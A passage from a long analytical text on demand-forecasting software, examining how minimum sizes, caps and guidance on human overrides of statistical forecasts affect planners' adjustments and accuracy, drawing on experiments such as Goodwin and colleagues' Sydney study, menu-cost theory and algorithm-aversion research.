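The percentages for enlarged adjustments are imprecise because they describe only 90 forecasts. In rumour months, 22 failures out of 28 would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 60% to 90%. That range assumes the forecasts are independent, but they are not, because one student could have contributed several.

Large adjustments without a promotion behind them usually failed to improve accuracy, whether or not the program had refused a smaller one first. In rumour months, 87.9% of the adjustments that passed the floor at the first attempt failed, compared with 78.6% of enlarged ones. In normal months, the figures were 85.6% and 92.9%. So the high failure rates also don't show that enlarging an adjustment is worse than making a large one to begin with.

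The enlarged adjustments also cannot account for the whole loss of accuracy. The floor group's average error was 3.7 points higher than the control group's, over 1,804 forecasts. The 90 forecasts with enlarged adjustments would each have needed to add about 74 points of error to cause all of that. But the average adjustment was only 31.2% of the forecast, and about a third of the enlarged ones improved accuracy. Some of the loss came from missed promotions. Much of the rest must have come from adjustments that the program accepted at once. Students may have learned to enter a large number immediately, which would fit the falling number of refusals, or the floor group may by chance have included more people who made wild forecasts.

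A more serious problem is that the floor seems to do almost no harm when errors are measured against actual sales. On that measure, the average error was 25.4% with the floor and 25.1% without it, compared with 22.3% for the unchanged statistical forecasts and 22.4% for the guidance group. Underlying demand is the fairer test of a forecaster's judgment, because nobody can predict noise, but a factory has to supply what customers buy.

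The two measures are also hard to reconcile. Measuring error against actual sales instead of underlying demand raises the control group's error by 1.7 points and lowers the floor group's by 1.7. The groups worked with the same four sales histories, and Goodwin and colleagues don't explain why the same noise would have opposite effects. They report similar results with median errors, so a few extreme forecasts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the evidence that the floor changed how students adjusted is stronger than the evidence on how much it reduced accuracy.

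It is also unclear whether the floor reduced the total amount of adjusting. The control group changed 38% of its forecasts by an average of 23.2%, or roughly 8.9% per forecast when the unchanged ones count as zero. The floor group changed 29% by an average of 31.2%, or roughly 9.0% per forecast. On these figures, students with the floor made fewer changes but moved the forecasts by about the same amount in total. However, Goodwin and colleagues write that the relative sizes of the groups' adjustments stayed similar when they averaged over all months, which would make the total higher with the floor. They may have averaged each student's adjustments first, which would give more weight to students who adjusted rarely but by a lot.

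The participants were students, not working planners, though most of the undergraduates had done 12 or 18 months of industrial training. They spent an average of 14 to 22 seconds on each forecast, depending on the sales history, and had no money at stake. The program showed them their accuracy at the end to encourage competition. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier research in which payment made no difference to the accuracy of such forecasts. To check whether careless participants had affected the results, they removed two students who never adjusted anything and ten who repeatedly lowered forecasts for promotion months, and found similar results.

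Neither precaution makes the task much like a planner's job. A planner who enlarges a forecast to get it past the software may have to defend the number to a manager next month, which could discourage the practice. But the rumour may have come from that same manager, and then the planner will be under more pressure to act on it than a student who reads it on a message board.

The students also seem to have discovered the minimum only by trying to make adjustments that were too small. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that future experiments announce the minimum beforehand and perhaps express it as a percentage. This might irritate people less, but they would also know exactly which number to enter.

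### Why the guidance achieved so little

Students warned against adjusting still adjusted 77% of the time in normal months and 78% in rumour months. When the program advised them to adjust for a promotion, they followed the advice in 48% of cases. Goodwin and colleagues rightly conclude that students often ignored the guidance, but it compares well with the ban on small adjustments. In normal and rumour months, the two groups adjusted nearly the same share of forecasts, and the guidance group adjusted far more often for promotions. The guidance therefore prevented about as many unnecessary overrides as the ban, without discouraging necessary ones.

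Accuracy failed to improve partly because the program advised students whether to adjust a forecast but not by how much. Of the 41 promotion forecasts that students changed on its advice, 25 became more accurate, and the guidance group's adjustments were the smallest of the three groups. De Baets and Harvey (2018) also found that people had trouble with size when they forecast sales disturbed by promotions. Under every type of support tested, people's forecasts were too low for promotion months and too high for normal ones.

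Goodwin and colleagues offer several reasons why students rejected good advice. The students had not asked for it, and people tend to follow advice more when they have requested it. It also appeared only after a student had made a decision, so it may have felt like a challenge, and showing it earlier might help. Finally, a short warning may have been less persuasive than the student's own reasons or a vivid rumour about heavy rain next month.

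They support this last explanation by pointing out that students ignored the advice most often in rumour months, but the difference, 78% against 77%, is too small to count as evidence. Rumours clearly tempted people to adjust, since the control group did so more than twice as often in rumour months as in normal ones. But once students had decided to adjust, a rumour made them no more likely to reject the advice, except in the floor group, where they rejected it noticeably more often.

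Students also rated the guidance as less acceptable. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the system would be acceptable to forecasters in companies, the floor group gave it an average of 3.35 and the guidance group 2.85. Silver has suggested that people may prefer restrictive systems because they leave fewer decisions to make. The guidance also interrupted people more, with about eleven messages per student compared with four refusals per student in the floor group. This could also explain the lower rating, but students who received more messages did not rate their system any lower. Because the question was about forecasters in companies, the answers may not reflect how the students themselves felt about being stopped.

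### Later research

A search of the literature found no replication of the ban on small adjustments, though one may exist. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews research on restriction and guidance and cites only the 2011 experiment for the finding that restrictive designs can backfire. The central result on minimum adjustment sizes therefore rests on 44 students and the control group they were compared with.

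*Guided Judgement for Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Sales Promotions*, Arvan's 2019 doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, describes a laboratory experiment with two types of guidance. Guidance made forecasts more accurate, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the most complex version of the task. Neither type was clearly better than the other, and giving people both did not always help. If guidance works mainly when the task is hard, the simple product histories used in 2011 may have been poorly suited to showing its benefits.

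Goodwin and colleagues had suggested combining advice with feedback on past results. A pharmaceutical company did something similar in 2007. It showed 21 of its forecasters how they had been adjusting the statistical forecasts and how accurate they had been, and trained them in how the statistical program worked. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, compared about a year of forecasts made before the feedback and training with three months of forecasts made afterward. (An SKU is a single stocked product.) The forecasters' adjustments became smaller relative to the statistical forecasts, and the share of upward adjustments fell from 57.1% to 53.6%. The share of forecasts left unchanged rose only from under 0.3% to 1.6%.

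Accuracy also improved, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.066). The company had no comparison group, and the later period covered only October to December, so something other than the training may have caused the change. Even so, professionals whose bonuses partly depended on accuracy reduced both the number and the relative size of their adjustments, whereas the floor in Sydney had reduced the number but increased the size.

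Feddersen's own experiment suggests that people can make fewer but more extreme changes even without a ban on small ones. About 230 online workers reviewed forecasts of food sales at Walmart and could earn a bonus for improving them. One group saw only the forecast. A second also saw its components, such as the weekly pattern and the effect of holidays, and a third could edit those components too. The groups adjusted 86%, 78% and 62% of the forecasts respectively. The third group's changes were the largest on average and varied the most, because redrawing one component could move many days' forecasts at once. The groups' average accuracy did not differ significantly.

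The bonus in this study doesn't show whether money would have changed the 2011 results, because it rewarded improvements without penalising mistakes and so encouraged people to take risks. The version that showed only the forecast also took less time for the same pay, and Feddersen suspects that it attracted more experienced workers. Still, the study shows that a company that sees fewer and larger overrides after changing its software can't assume that a restriction caused them, since a more powerful editing tool can have the same effect.

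Petropoulos and colleagues used past forecasts from a pharmaceutical company to estimate the effect of a different restriction, which cancelled a planner's adjustment in the month after a "big loss". A big loss was a month in which the planner had more than doubled the error. The next month's adjusted forecast was on average 14.2% less accurate than the software's. Across all months, the planners' forecasts were 2.1% less accurate than the software's. Cancelling every adjustment after a big loss would have made them 1.1% more accurate than the software's, while advice that stopped half of these adjustments would have left them 0.6% less accurate. Averaging the planner's forecast with the software's in those months did best, with a result 1.9% more accurate than the software's.

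These calculations use adjustments that planners had already made, so they leave out any reaction to the rule. A planner barred from adjusting in March can't evade the ban by making a larger adjustment, but could make the change in April instead, or avoid making a risky but useful adjustment in February. A planner who knows that the software will halve every change might double it. The Sydney experiment is valuable because it let people react, and their reactions were enough to defeat the purpose of the rule.

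Averaging has the advantage of shrinking adjustments, whereas a minimum size encourages people to enlarge them. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a more elaborate version, in which an algorithm learns how much weight to give human judgment. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, this method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast themselves.

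People may also react differently when the forecast comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers respond more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in traditional ones, even when the two perform equally well. The students in 2011 were overriding a conventional statistical forecast, so planners who have just seen an AI system make a mistake may be more determined than they were to get past a floor on adjustment size.

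## Why a minimum size makes overrides rarer and larger

The students in Sydney who could not make small adjustments made fewer but larger ones. A minimum size can have this effect for several reasons, some far more harmful than others.

Suppose a planner wants to change five forecasts by 10, 10, 30, 70 and 180 cases, an average of 60, but the company forbids changes smaller than 50. If the planner drops the three small changes and keeps the other two, the average rises to 125, although neither remaining change is larger than it would have been without the minimum. This effect is *selection*. If the planner drops only the two changes of 10 and enters 50 where the evidence suggested 30, the average is 100. This is *inflation*. If the planner is tired of struggling with the software and drops the change of 70 along with the three small ones, only the change of 180 is left. This is *deterrence*,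 in which people stop making even changes that the rule allows and the forecast needs.

All three effects raise the average in this example, but inflation raises it the least, even though it is the only one in which anyone enters a bigger number. A company that looks only at the average size of its overrides therefore can't tell what effect its minimum size has had.

### A floor of 29 units in the model

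In the earlier model of routine and event cases, overrides larger than about 29 units reduce the squared error on average, and smaller ones increase it. A company that knew this would set its minimum override size at 29 units. The table shows how much the effect of that minimum depends on the assumptions about the planners.

| Planners' response | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Average size | Event cases left alone, out of 100 | Mean squared error |
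|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1,000 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Selection only | 57 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| Selection, and planners give up 30% of the remaining event overrides | 42 | 49 | 66 | 91 |
| Everyone who wants between 14.5 and 29 units enters 29 | 248 | 34 | 27 | 145 |
| No overrides allowed | 0 | | 100 | 182.5 |

Without a floor, the planner changes every case, because the planner's impression is never exactly zero. With selection alone, the floor reduces overrides to 5.7% of cases and halves the mean squared error, as its designer hoped. The error in event cases rises from 100 to about 220, because the planner can no longer make small corrections there. But the error in routine cases, which are nine times as common, falls from 100 to about 31.

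Inflating small changes to meet the minimum reverses the result. Suppose a planner wants to change a forecast by *s* units, where *s* is below the minimum of 29. If the planner's estimate is right, leaving the default alone will miss by *s*, and entering a change of 29 will miss by 29 − *s*. The second miss is smaller whenever *s* is more than 14.5, half the minimum. A planner who trusts their own estimate and wants the most accurate forecast the software will accept should therefore round up any change above 14.5 and drop any change below it, even if they aren't stubborn and don't want to defeat the rule.

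The planner's estimate is much less reliable in a routine case than in an event case. Suppose the planner thinks the forecast needs 20 more units. In a routine case, most of that impression is noise, and the needed correction is only 4 units on average. Leaving the forecast alone would miss by 4 on average, while entering 29 would overshoot by 25. In an event case, the needed correction is about 19 units, so entering 29 would overshoot by about 10, which is better than missing by about 19 by doing nothing.

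About 87% of the planners who want an adjustment of between 14.5 and 29 units are dealing with routine cases. If every planner in this range enters 29, the enlarged adjustments in routine cases add about 103 to the mean squared error, and those in event cases subtract about 8. The total is 145, which is worse than with no floor but better than with no overrides. If planners enlarged their adjustments only in event cases, the error would fall to about 42, lower than with selection alone. The Sydney results show the same pattern, since most of the enlarged adjustments for promotions improved the forecast and very few of those in normal months did.

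The floor works better than free overrides if fewer than about 53% of the planners in that middle group inflate their overrides, and worse if more do.

The floor's benefit also shrinks if it deters planners from making overrides. Each tenth of the remaining event overrides that planners give up adds about 14 to the mean squared error, so losing 36% of them cancels the benefit, even if nobody inflates their adjustments. If planners give up 15% of their event overrides, which is roughly how much attempts fell in promotion months in Sydney, the floor breaks even when only about 30% of the middle group also inflate theirs.

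A designer who expects planners to round up might do better with a higher floor. If every planner who wants at least half the floor rounds up to it, the effective threshold for intervening is half the official one. With a floor of 58, planners who want less than 29 units then leave the forecast alone, which is the right cutoff. The mean squared error is about 80 if everyone inflates and about 96 if nobody does, compared with 145 and 50 for a floor of 29. The higher floor is a poor choice if planners follow it as intended, but in this model it is never worse than free overrides, provided it doesn't also discourage large changes. That is a big proviso, because a floor of 58 blocks many adjustments that planners have good reason to make.

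### How to tell the effects apart

A company that logs overrides can compare how many were large enough to meet the floor before and after introducing the floor. Selection leaves this number unchanged, at 57 per 1,000 cases in the model. Deterrence reduces it, while inflation increases it, to as many as 248 per 1,000 in the model, and the additional overrides cluster at the smallest size the software accepts.

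The minimum may not explain all the bunching at that size, because people like round numbers. If the minimum is 50 cases, many planners would have entered exactly 50 anyway. The company should compare the number of overrides of exactly 50 cases before and after introducing the minimum, or set the minimum at a less round number, such as 47.

Missed overrides leave no entry in the log, so finding them requires checking unchanged defaults against what happened. Selection alone should cause some increase in missed overrides. In the model, planners leave 52 of every 100 event cases unadjusted, mostly because they wanted only a small change. Deterrence adds cases in which the default was wrong by much more than the floor and the planner could have corrected it.

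It also helps to record attempts that the software refuses, as the Sydney program did. The group with the floor made 169 fewer adjustments than the control group. Students abandoned 79 adjustments after a refusal and never attempted the other 90. More than half of the reduction therefore came before the program had refused anything in the month concerned.

Selection could explain most of the larger average adjustment, although Goodwin and colleagues write that it was probably due to people trying to get round the ban. The program refused 28% of attempted adjustments as too small. If 28% of the control group's adjustments were also below the floor, and these averaged between 5% and 10% of the forecast, deleting them alone would raise that group's average from 23.2% to between 28% and 30%. The floor group's average was 31.2%. The 5% to 10% range is a guess, because the article does not give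 the sizes of the control group's small adjustments.

Students certainly inflated some adjustments, since the program recorded 90 that they enlarged after a refusal. But the average size of adjustments is poor evidence of inflation. The average movement per forecast, with unchanged forecasts counted as zero, is a better measure because losing the small adjustments can only lower it. Goodwin and colleagues found that this average was also higher with the floor than without it, so something must have more than offset that loss.

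In promotion months, students in the floor group attempted fewer adjustments than the control group but enlarged 34 of those that the program refused. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so a simple count of large adjustments would have been misleading. The program refused 19% of attempts. If the same share of the control group's 301 promotion adjustments were below the floor, about 245 were large enough to pass, and the floor group made 243. A company with only these two numbers might wrongly conclude that its floor had removed the small adjustments and left the rest alone.

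Students in Sydney enlarged 53% of all refused adjustments, which matches the model's break-even share only by coincidence. The Sydney figure includes tiny adjustments, whereas the model's covers only people who wanted adjustments at least half the size of the floor. The model's numbers are also invented, so they can illustrate how a floor might backfire but can't be used to estimate how often real floors do.

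### When each change has a cost

Rare, large changes can also appear where no rule forbids small ones, if every change takes time or money. For example, Goodwin and colleagues cite an estimate that a pharmaceutical company spent 80 hours of managers' time each month on meetings held only to agree on and adjust forecasts.

Economists have studied such costs mainly in price setting, where they call the fixed cost of changing a price a *menu cost*. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) models a firm whose most profitable price moves up and down at random. The firm loses more the further its price is from this target, and it pays the same fixed cost for any price change, small or large. If the target has no trend, the best policy is to leave the price alone until the gap reaches a certain size in either direction, then close the whole gap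 at once. The range of gaps in which the firm does nothing is the *inaction band*.

The width of the band follows from a short calculation. Let *w* be the distance from zero to the edge of the band, σ² the variance of the target's movement in a month, *c* the fixed cost of a change and *B* the monthly loss from a gap of one unit, which grows with the square of the gap. A random walk that starts at zero takes *w*²/σ² months on average to reach the edge, and its average squared gap along the way is *w*²/6. Ignoring interest, the firm's average monthly cost is therefore

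*Bw*²/6 + *c*σ²/*w*²

The first part is the loss from prices that are somewhat wrong, and the second is the cost of changing them. The total is lowest when

*w*⁴ = 6*c*σ²/*B*

So the width of the band is proportional to the fourth root of the cost of a change, and the frequency of changes is inversely proportional to the square root of that cost. This agrees with the relationships that Alvarez and colleagues derive. If a change becomes 16 times as expensive, the firm makes a quarter as many changes, each twice as large, and the average squared gap becomes four times as large.

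Because of the fourth root, cutting the cost to one ten-thousandth of its size still leaves a band a tenth as wide. If planners behave like these firms, even an extra screen or a confirmation click could remove some of their smallest overrides.

A firm that waits makes a large change because the gap has become large, and the change matches the gap exactly. In contrast, a student in Sydney who entered 32 units after the program rejected 20 was responding to the same forecast and evidence as a moment earlier. Waiting and inflating an adjustment both lead to fewer and larger overrides in the log, but only inflating makes an override larger than the person believes it should be.

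### How closely people follow the theory

In *Time and State Dependence in an Ss Decision Experiment* (Magnani, Gorry and Oprea, 2016), participants ran a simulated company whose ideal price moved at random five times a second. They earned less the further their own price was from the ideal, and could pay a fixed cost at any time to close the gap. On average, they did so at gaps very close to the best threshold. But they didn't have true inaction bands, because they sometimes changed the price when the gap was still small and sometimes let the gap grow past the threshold.

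Magnani and colleagues' participants had a much easier task than a planner does. According to their instructions, the ideal price was always visible on the screen, and pressing the space bar moved the company's price exactly onto it. Participants only had to decide when to act. They could not misjudge the size of the correction, and such misjudgments cause most of the harm in the forecasting model.

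Real prices don't fit the simple theory perfectly either. *Small and Large Price Changes and the Propagation of Monetary Shocks* (Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi, 2014) reports both small and large changes in French and American consumer prices. Under the simple theory, a firm that can check its price for free and pays only to change it should never make a small change.

One possible reason is that firms also incur a cost when they check whether a price is wrong. If that is the only cost, the firm in the 2010 model checks at regular intervals and corrects any gap it finds, so many of its changes are small. This suggests that the override log could also help identify what makes overrides rarer. If small overrides remain common as the total falls, the obstacle is probably the effort of examining the outputs. If small overrides disappear, the obstacle is more likely to be the effort or rules involved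 in changing an output.

*The Effects of Menu Costs on Retail Performance* examines the opposite case, in which changes became cheaper. An international grocery chain introduced electronic shelf labels in 2015, so staff no longer had to replace paper ones. Price changes became more frequent and smaller, as the theory predicts, and most of the additional changes were reductions. Gross margins rose by much more than the savings in labour, mainly on products with a short shelf life, which suggests that the small changes the old labels had prevented were worth making.

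The most relevant case is a set of nine hotels whose managers receive price recommendations from an outside company's algorithm. If a manager does nothing, the old price stays in force, not the recommended one. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) found in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation for a given room and date changed about every seven days, while managers changed the price about every 35 days and seldom by a small amount. The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%.

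Waiting to change prices was expensive. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the managers' changes reduced the loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often.

They also estimate that the algorithm exaggerated its recommended changes by about 20%. The company that designed it wanted managers to update prices more often than the managers found worthwhile, and larger recommendations were more likely to get their attention. This resembles the inflation in Sydney, with the designer in the student's position, because anyone who wants a change has a reason to ask for a larger one when small changes don't take effect.

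The evidence for the exaggeration is indirect, because Garcia and colleagues could not inspect the algorithm. They inferred it partly from the prices managers set by hand, which moved by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. But managers might discount a recommendation for other reasons, such as a belief that their regular guests dislike sudden price changes.

### When small errors accumulate

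A hotel price that is slightly wrong today will still be wrong tomorrow unless someone changes it. But with sales forecasts, the software produces a new one each month. Whether a company can safely leave small errors alone depends on how one error relates to the next.

If the errors are independent and fall on both sides of zero, they largely cancel. A monthly forecast that typically misses by 20 cases in either direction will miss the total for the year by about 70. Trying to correct such errors makes the results worse, as the statistician W. Edwards Deming showed with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's version, someone drops marbles one at a time through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, aiming for a target. If the person moves the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss, the next marble misses by its own chance error minus the previous one, so the variance of the results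 doubles. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* uses Deming's word *tampering* for harmful changes made in response to chance events. A minimum override size helps prevent tampering as long as people don't respond by making larger overrides.

If the forecast errors drift, each building on the last, they grow until they exceed the minimum override size. The planner is then allowed to correct the whole amount. The minimum delays the correction but roughly limits how bad the forecast can get before then, much like an inaction band.

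A minimum override size works worst when the error is small and constant, because the error never becomes large enough to correct. Suppose the software forecasts 20 cases too few every month and the minimum is 29. By the end of the year, the factory is 240 cases short, and the rule has never allowed the planner to correct a month's forecast exactly. Inflating the override to 29 would help, since it turns a shortage of 20 into a surplus of 9. If surplus stock keeps, the planner could do better by adding 29 cases in two months out of every three, which supplies 58 of the 60 cases needed. The log would then show fairly large overrides in most months and none in the others, and an auditor might well mistake those overrides for errors.

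Many forecasting programs reduce this problem by learning from recent sales. With simple exponential smoothing, the program adjusts its forecast each month by a fixed share of its latest error. If that share is 30% and sales rise permanently by 20 cases, the forecast is 14 cases too low after one update and about 5 too low after four. A floor does little harm in that time. But a program with a faulty data feed, or one that isn't set up to learn from its errors, will keep missing by 20 cases.

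Small errors can also add up across products when one software fault makes every forecast slightly too high. Each error may be too small for the floor to let a planner correct it, even though together they create a large surplus in the warehouse. Engineers who adjust manufacturing processes have a similar problem. According to *Multivariate bounded process adjustment schemes*, when each adjustment has a fixed cost and only one measurement matters, the best policy is to make no adjustment while that measurement stays within a band, but the right boundary is hard to work out when several measurements matter together. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by applying the floor to individual products but letting planners correct the total for a whole product group, where a shared fault is much easier to see.

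## Limits on how far a person may change the output

Unlike a floor, a size cap forbids large adjustments and allows small ones. With a cap of 29 cases, a planner who is overly influenced by a sales target can add at most 29 cases of error. But the cap still allows needless changes of 5 or 10 cases, and the planner can barely respond if a promotion is about to double demand.

A company might still want a cap, because a little control can persuade people to use software that they would otherwise reject.

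### How little control people will accept

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly.

Participants predicted students' percentile ranks in a maths test, a task much like the one Sele and Chugunova later used. The researchers told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The bonus was up to $5 in a laboratory experiment with 288 people and up to 50 cents in an online experiment with 816. The table shows how many chose the model.

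| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | | 68% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | |

In both experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts made more accurate forecasts than those who could not, because more of them used the model. Lowering the limit on changes from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. But with about 208 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 12 percentage points.

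People who chose the model made smaller changes under tighter caps, moving its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles under the cap of 10, 2.6 under the cap of 5 and 1.3 under the cap of 2. Dietvorst and colleagues were surprised that people with the tighter caps didn't use more of the range they were allowed. If the tighter caps had only cut the largest changes down to the limit, and people under the cap of 10 had spread their changes evenly between 0 and 10, the averages under the tighter caps would have been about 3.8 and 1.8. People seem instead to have scaled down all their changes to fit the cap. In Sydney, by contrast, the floor led some students to make larger changes.

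A third experiment tested whether people would still accept a cap on their changes after seeing the results. In the first of two rounds, the researchers assigned 818 online participants to accept the model's forecasts, change them by up to 10 percentiles or change them freely. People were more satisfied when they could make changes, but no less satisfied with the cap than without it. After learning how far off their forecasts had been, participants chose a method for the second round. Of those who had adjusted forecasts with the cap, 53% chose to do so again, compared with 51% of those who had adjusted them freely.

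In that second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted within the cap, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. People chose their own methods, so differences between the people who chose each one may partly explain these results. But the researchers had randomly offered people either capped or free adjustments, and the group offered capped adjustments was also more accurate.

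### What the control is worth

By a rough estimate from these figures, the average miss is about 21.5 percentiles if 47% of people use a model they cannot change and the rest forecast alone. It falls to about 19.9 if allowing capped adjustments raises the share using the model to 70%. The average miss of the adjusted forecasts could rise from 17.9 to about 20.3 before the benefit of wider use disappeared. The estimate combines results from different experiments, but it shows why a company might tolerate some bad adjustments.

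The benefit depends on people being able to refuse the algorithm. In these experiments, anyone who declined the model had to forecast without seeing its predictions. A planner usually sees the software's forecast, which takes effect if the planner does nothing. In the laboratory experiment, a fourth group always saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely. Nobody in that group missed by more than 28 percentiles on average, whereas some people who forecast alone did much worse. Showing everyone the model's forecast may therefore prevent some of the worst errors without limiting how much they can change it.

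The power to override made much less difference in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, where participants chose between an algorithm and another person and could change the predictions of either. Dietvorst and colleagues found in an additional experiment that letting people adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles made them more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts (from 46% to 69%) and another person's (from 21% to 41%). People may dislike committing to any forecast they can't change. If so, control should make both sources more attractive and have little effect on the choice between them.

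An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues includes an experiment in which 1,040 online participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. About three quarters chose to use the model's forecasts, whether they could change all of them by up to 5 ranks or change 10 of the 20 by any amount, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. But people who could make 10 unlimited changes were no more accurate than those who could make none. Those limited to 5 ranks were somewhat more accurate than both other groups, although neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

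In all these experiments, the model had already used every fact that participants saw, so a large change was unlikely to reflect new information. This favours a cap, but it may not be true in a company. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. They also did not test professional forecasters, or caps below 2 percentiles or above 10.

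### A cap of 29 units in the model

The planner does have such information in the earlier model of routine and event cases. If the cap is 29 units, a planner who wants a larger change enters 29.

| | Routine cases | Event cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 25 | 1,600 | 182.5 |
| Free overrides | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cap of 29 | 98 | 483 | 137 |

The 29-unit cap barely reduces error in routine cases, because fewer than 1% of the planner's changes exceed it. In event cases, the planner wants to exceed the cap almost half the time. Those changes would average 53 units, but the cap cuts them to 29. The mean squared error for event cases is almost five times as high as with free overrides. A tighter cap of 10 units raises the overall mean squared error to about 152, while a looser cap of 60 lowers it to about 106, close to the result with no cap.

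The cap restricts the same 57 overrides per 1,000 that a floor of 29 would have let through. Of these, 48 are in event cases, where overrides are most valuable.

Planners might also respond to a cap by making all their changes smaller, as Dietvorst's participants seem to have done. If they halved every change they wanted to make and then applied the cap, the error in routine cases would fall from 98 to about 31. The error in event cases would rise to about 569, but the overall error would be about 85, lower than with free overrides. The benefit would come entirely from the smaller changes, since the cap itself would still increase the error in event cases.

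A cap on overrides is meant to increase acceptance of the software, but it could eventually have the opposite effect. According to *Forecasting*, rare large errors are conspicuous and can lead people to lose trust in software without good reason. Under a cap, planners would see those errors but be unable to correct them.

### Letting people set limits for the software

A cap on adjustments ties the final output to the software's, so it works badly when the software fails. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses the reverse arrangement, in which a person limits the algorithm. In its example, pricing software recommends charging $5.10 a gallon at a petrol station. The manager thinks any price above $5.00 is too high, because a station around the corner charges $4.80. The price becomes $5.00. The manager would have accepted a recommendation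 of $4.90.

If *A* is the algorithm's output and *H* is the person's upper limit, the final decision is the smaller of the two. Let *l*(*x*) be the loss from a decision *x*, which is lowest at the best decision and never falls as *x* moves further away on either side. The person's contribution is then

benefit = average of [*l*(*A*) − *l*(*H*)] when *H* is below *A*, and zero otherwise

A limit above the best decision can't do harm, because it only lowers outputs that were too high, but a limit below the best decision can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Setting a very high limit avoids this problem, but such a limit will rarely have any effect.

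Chen and colleagues show that such limits usually stop helping when more data makes the algorithm more accurate but does not improve the person's limit. Suppose the software estimates demand by averaging *n* past observations with variance σ². An upper limit chosen without using the data is sure to help if its mean squared shortfall, when it is too low, is at most σ²/(2*n*). With 50 observations and a standard deviation of 100 cases, the limit can typically be 10 cases too low and still be sure to help. With 5,000 observations, it can be only 1 case too low.

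More data won't help if the software has the wrong model, has corrupted data or ignores something important, such as a competitor's prices. Even a crude human limit can then improve the result. Suppose one sales record in ten is 300 cases too high because of a reporting error. The software's forecasts will be about 30 cases too high, however many records it has. If true demand never exceeds 1,500, Chen and colleagues' result implies that an upper limit of 1,470 or more can't make any forecast worse.

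But that limit would help only with the highest forecasts. If true demand is 1,000 and the software forecasts 1,030, the limit has no effect. Limits of this kind are good at stopping absurd errors, but they don't correct plausible ones. In Chen and colleagues' illustration of a wrong model, an analyst tests several prices, finds that 5 earned the most and restricts the algorithm to prices between 4 and 6. The best price is 4, but the algorithm's formula gives about 5.05, which the limit doesn't change because it is inside the range.

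A cap on how far planners may change a forecast can prevent them from correcting large software errors. If a data fault makes the software forecast 5,000 cases instead of 1,000, a planner who may change the figure by at most 29 cases can reduce it only to 4,971. A ceiling of 1,500 on the forecast itself, set in advance, would remove most of the error. A company could use both rules, as long as the ceiling takes precedence and someone raises it before an unusually large promotion.

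### When people make the rare large errors

In the model so far, the software makes the rare large errors. Suppose instead that the software's errors always have a standard deviation of 10, while the planner's have a standard deviation of 5 in 90% of cases and 40 in the other 10%. The planner is usually more accurate than the software, but sometimes mistypes a number or believes a false rumour. This swaps the two sets of errors, so the planner wants adjustments of the same sizes as before.

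| Rule | Software makes the rare large errors | Planner makes the rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 182.5 | 100 |
| Free overrides | 100 | 182.5 |
| Floor of 29, smaller changes dropped | 50 | 232.5 |
| Cap of 29 | 137 | 76 |

The floor goes from the best rule to the worst because it now blocks the planner's small, mostly accurate corrections and allows the blunders. The cap becomes the best of the four rules because it keeps the small corrections and limits the damage from the blunders. A tighter cap of 15 would reduce the error further, to about 45.

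### What to find out before choosing

The planner's adjustments have the same sizes whether the software or the planner makes the rare large errors, so the company has to compare the overrides with what actually happened to tell the two situations apart. On average, an adjustment of 40 units greatly reduces the squared error when the software makes the large errors and increases it by the same amount when the planner makes them. Small adjustments have the opposite effect in each situation, so the company needs to examine large and small overrides separately.

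The limit should also treat increases and reductions separately, since large reductions did better than large increases in the company data. Capping only increases would fit that evidence better than capping both, though the company would need an exception for promotions.

The company should ideally make this comparison before introducing either rule, because a rule changes the evidence. Once there is a cap, the log no longer contains large overrides, so nobody can check whether they would have helped. The company can avoid this by asking planners to record the number they would have entered without the cap. Planners may take less care over a number that has no effect, but even a rough record would show whether the cap is blocking useful corrections.

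Past overrides reveal little about failures that have not happened yet. If the software fails badly once every five years, a two-year log may contain only the planners' mistakes and make a tight cap look ideal. The designer also needs to know what could make the software fail and whether the planner could notice independently. Chen and colleagues cite research by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova on a child maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault sometimes produced wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the AI's recommendations when it had made a mistake. Where people can recognise such failures, a tight cap stops them from making the most important corrections.

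## Requiring a reason or a second person's approval

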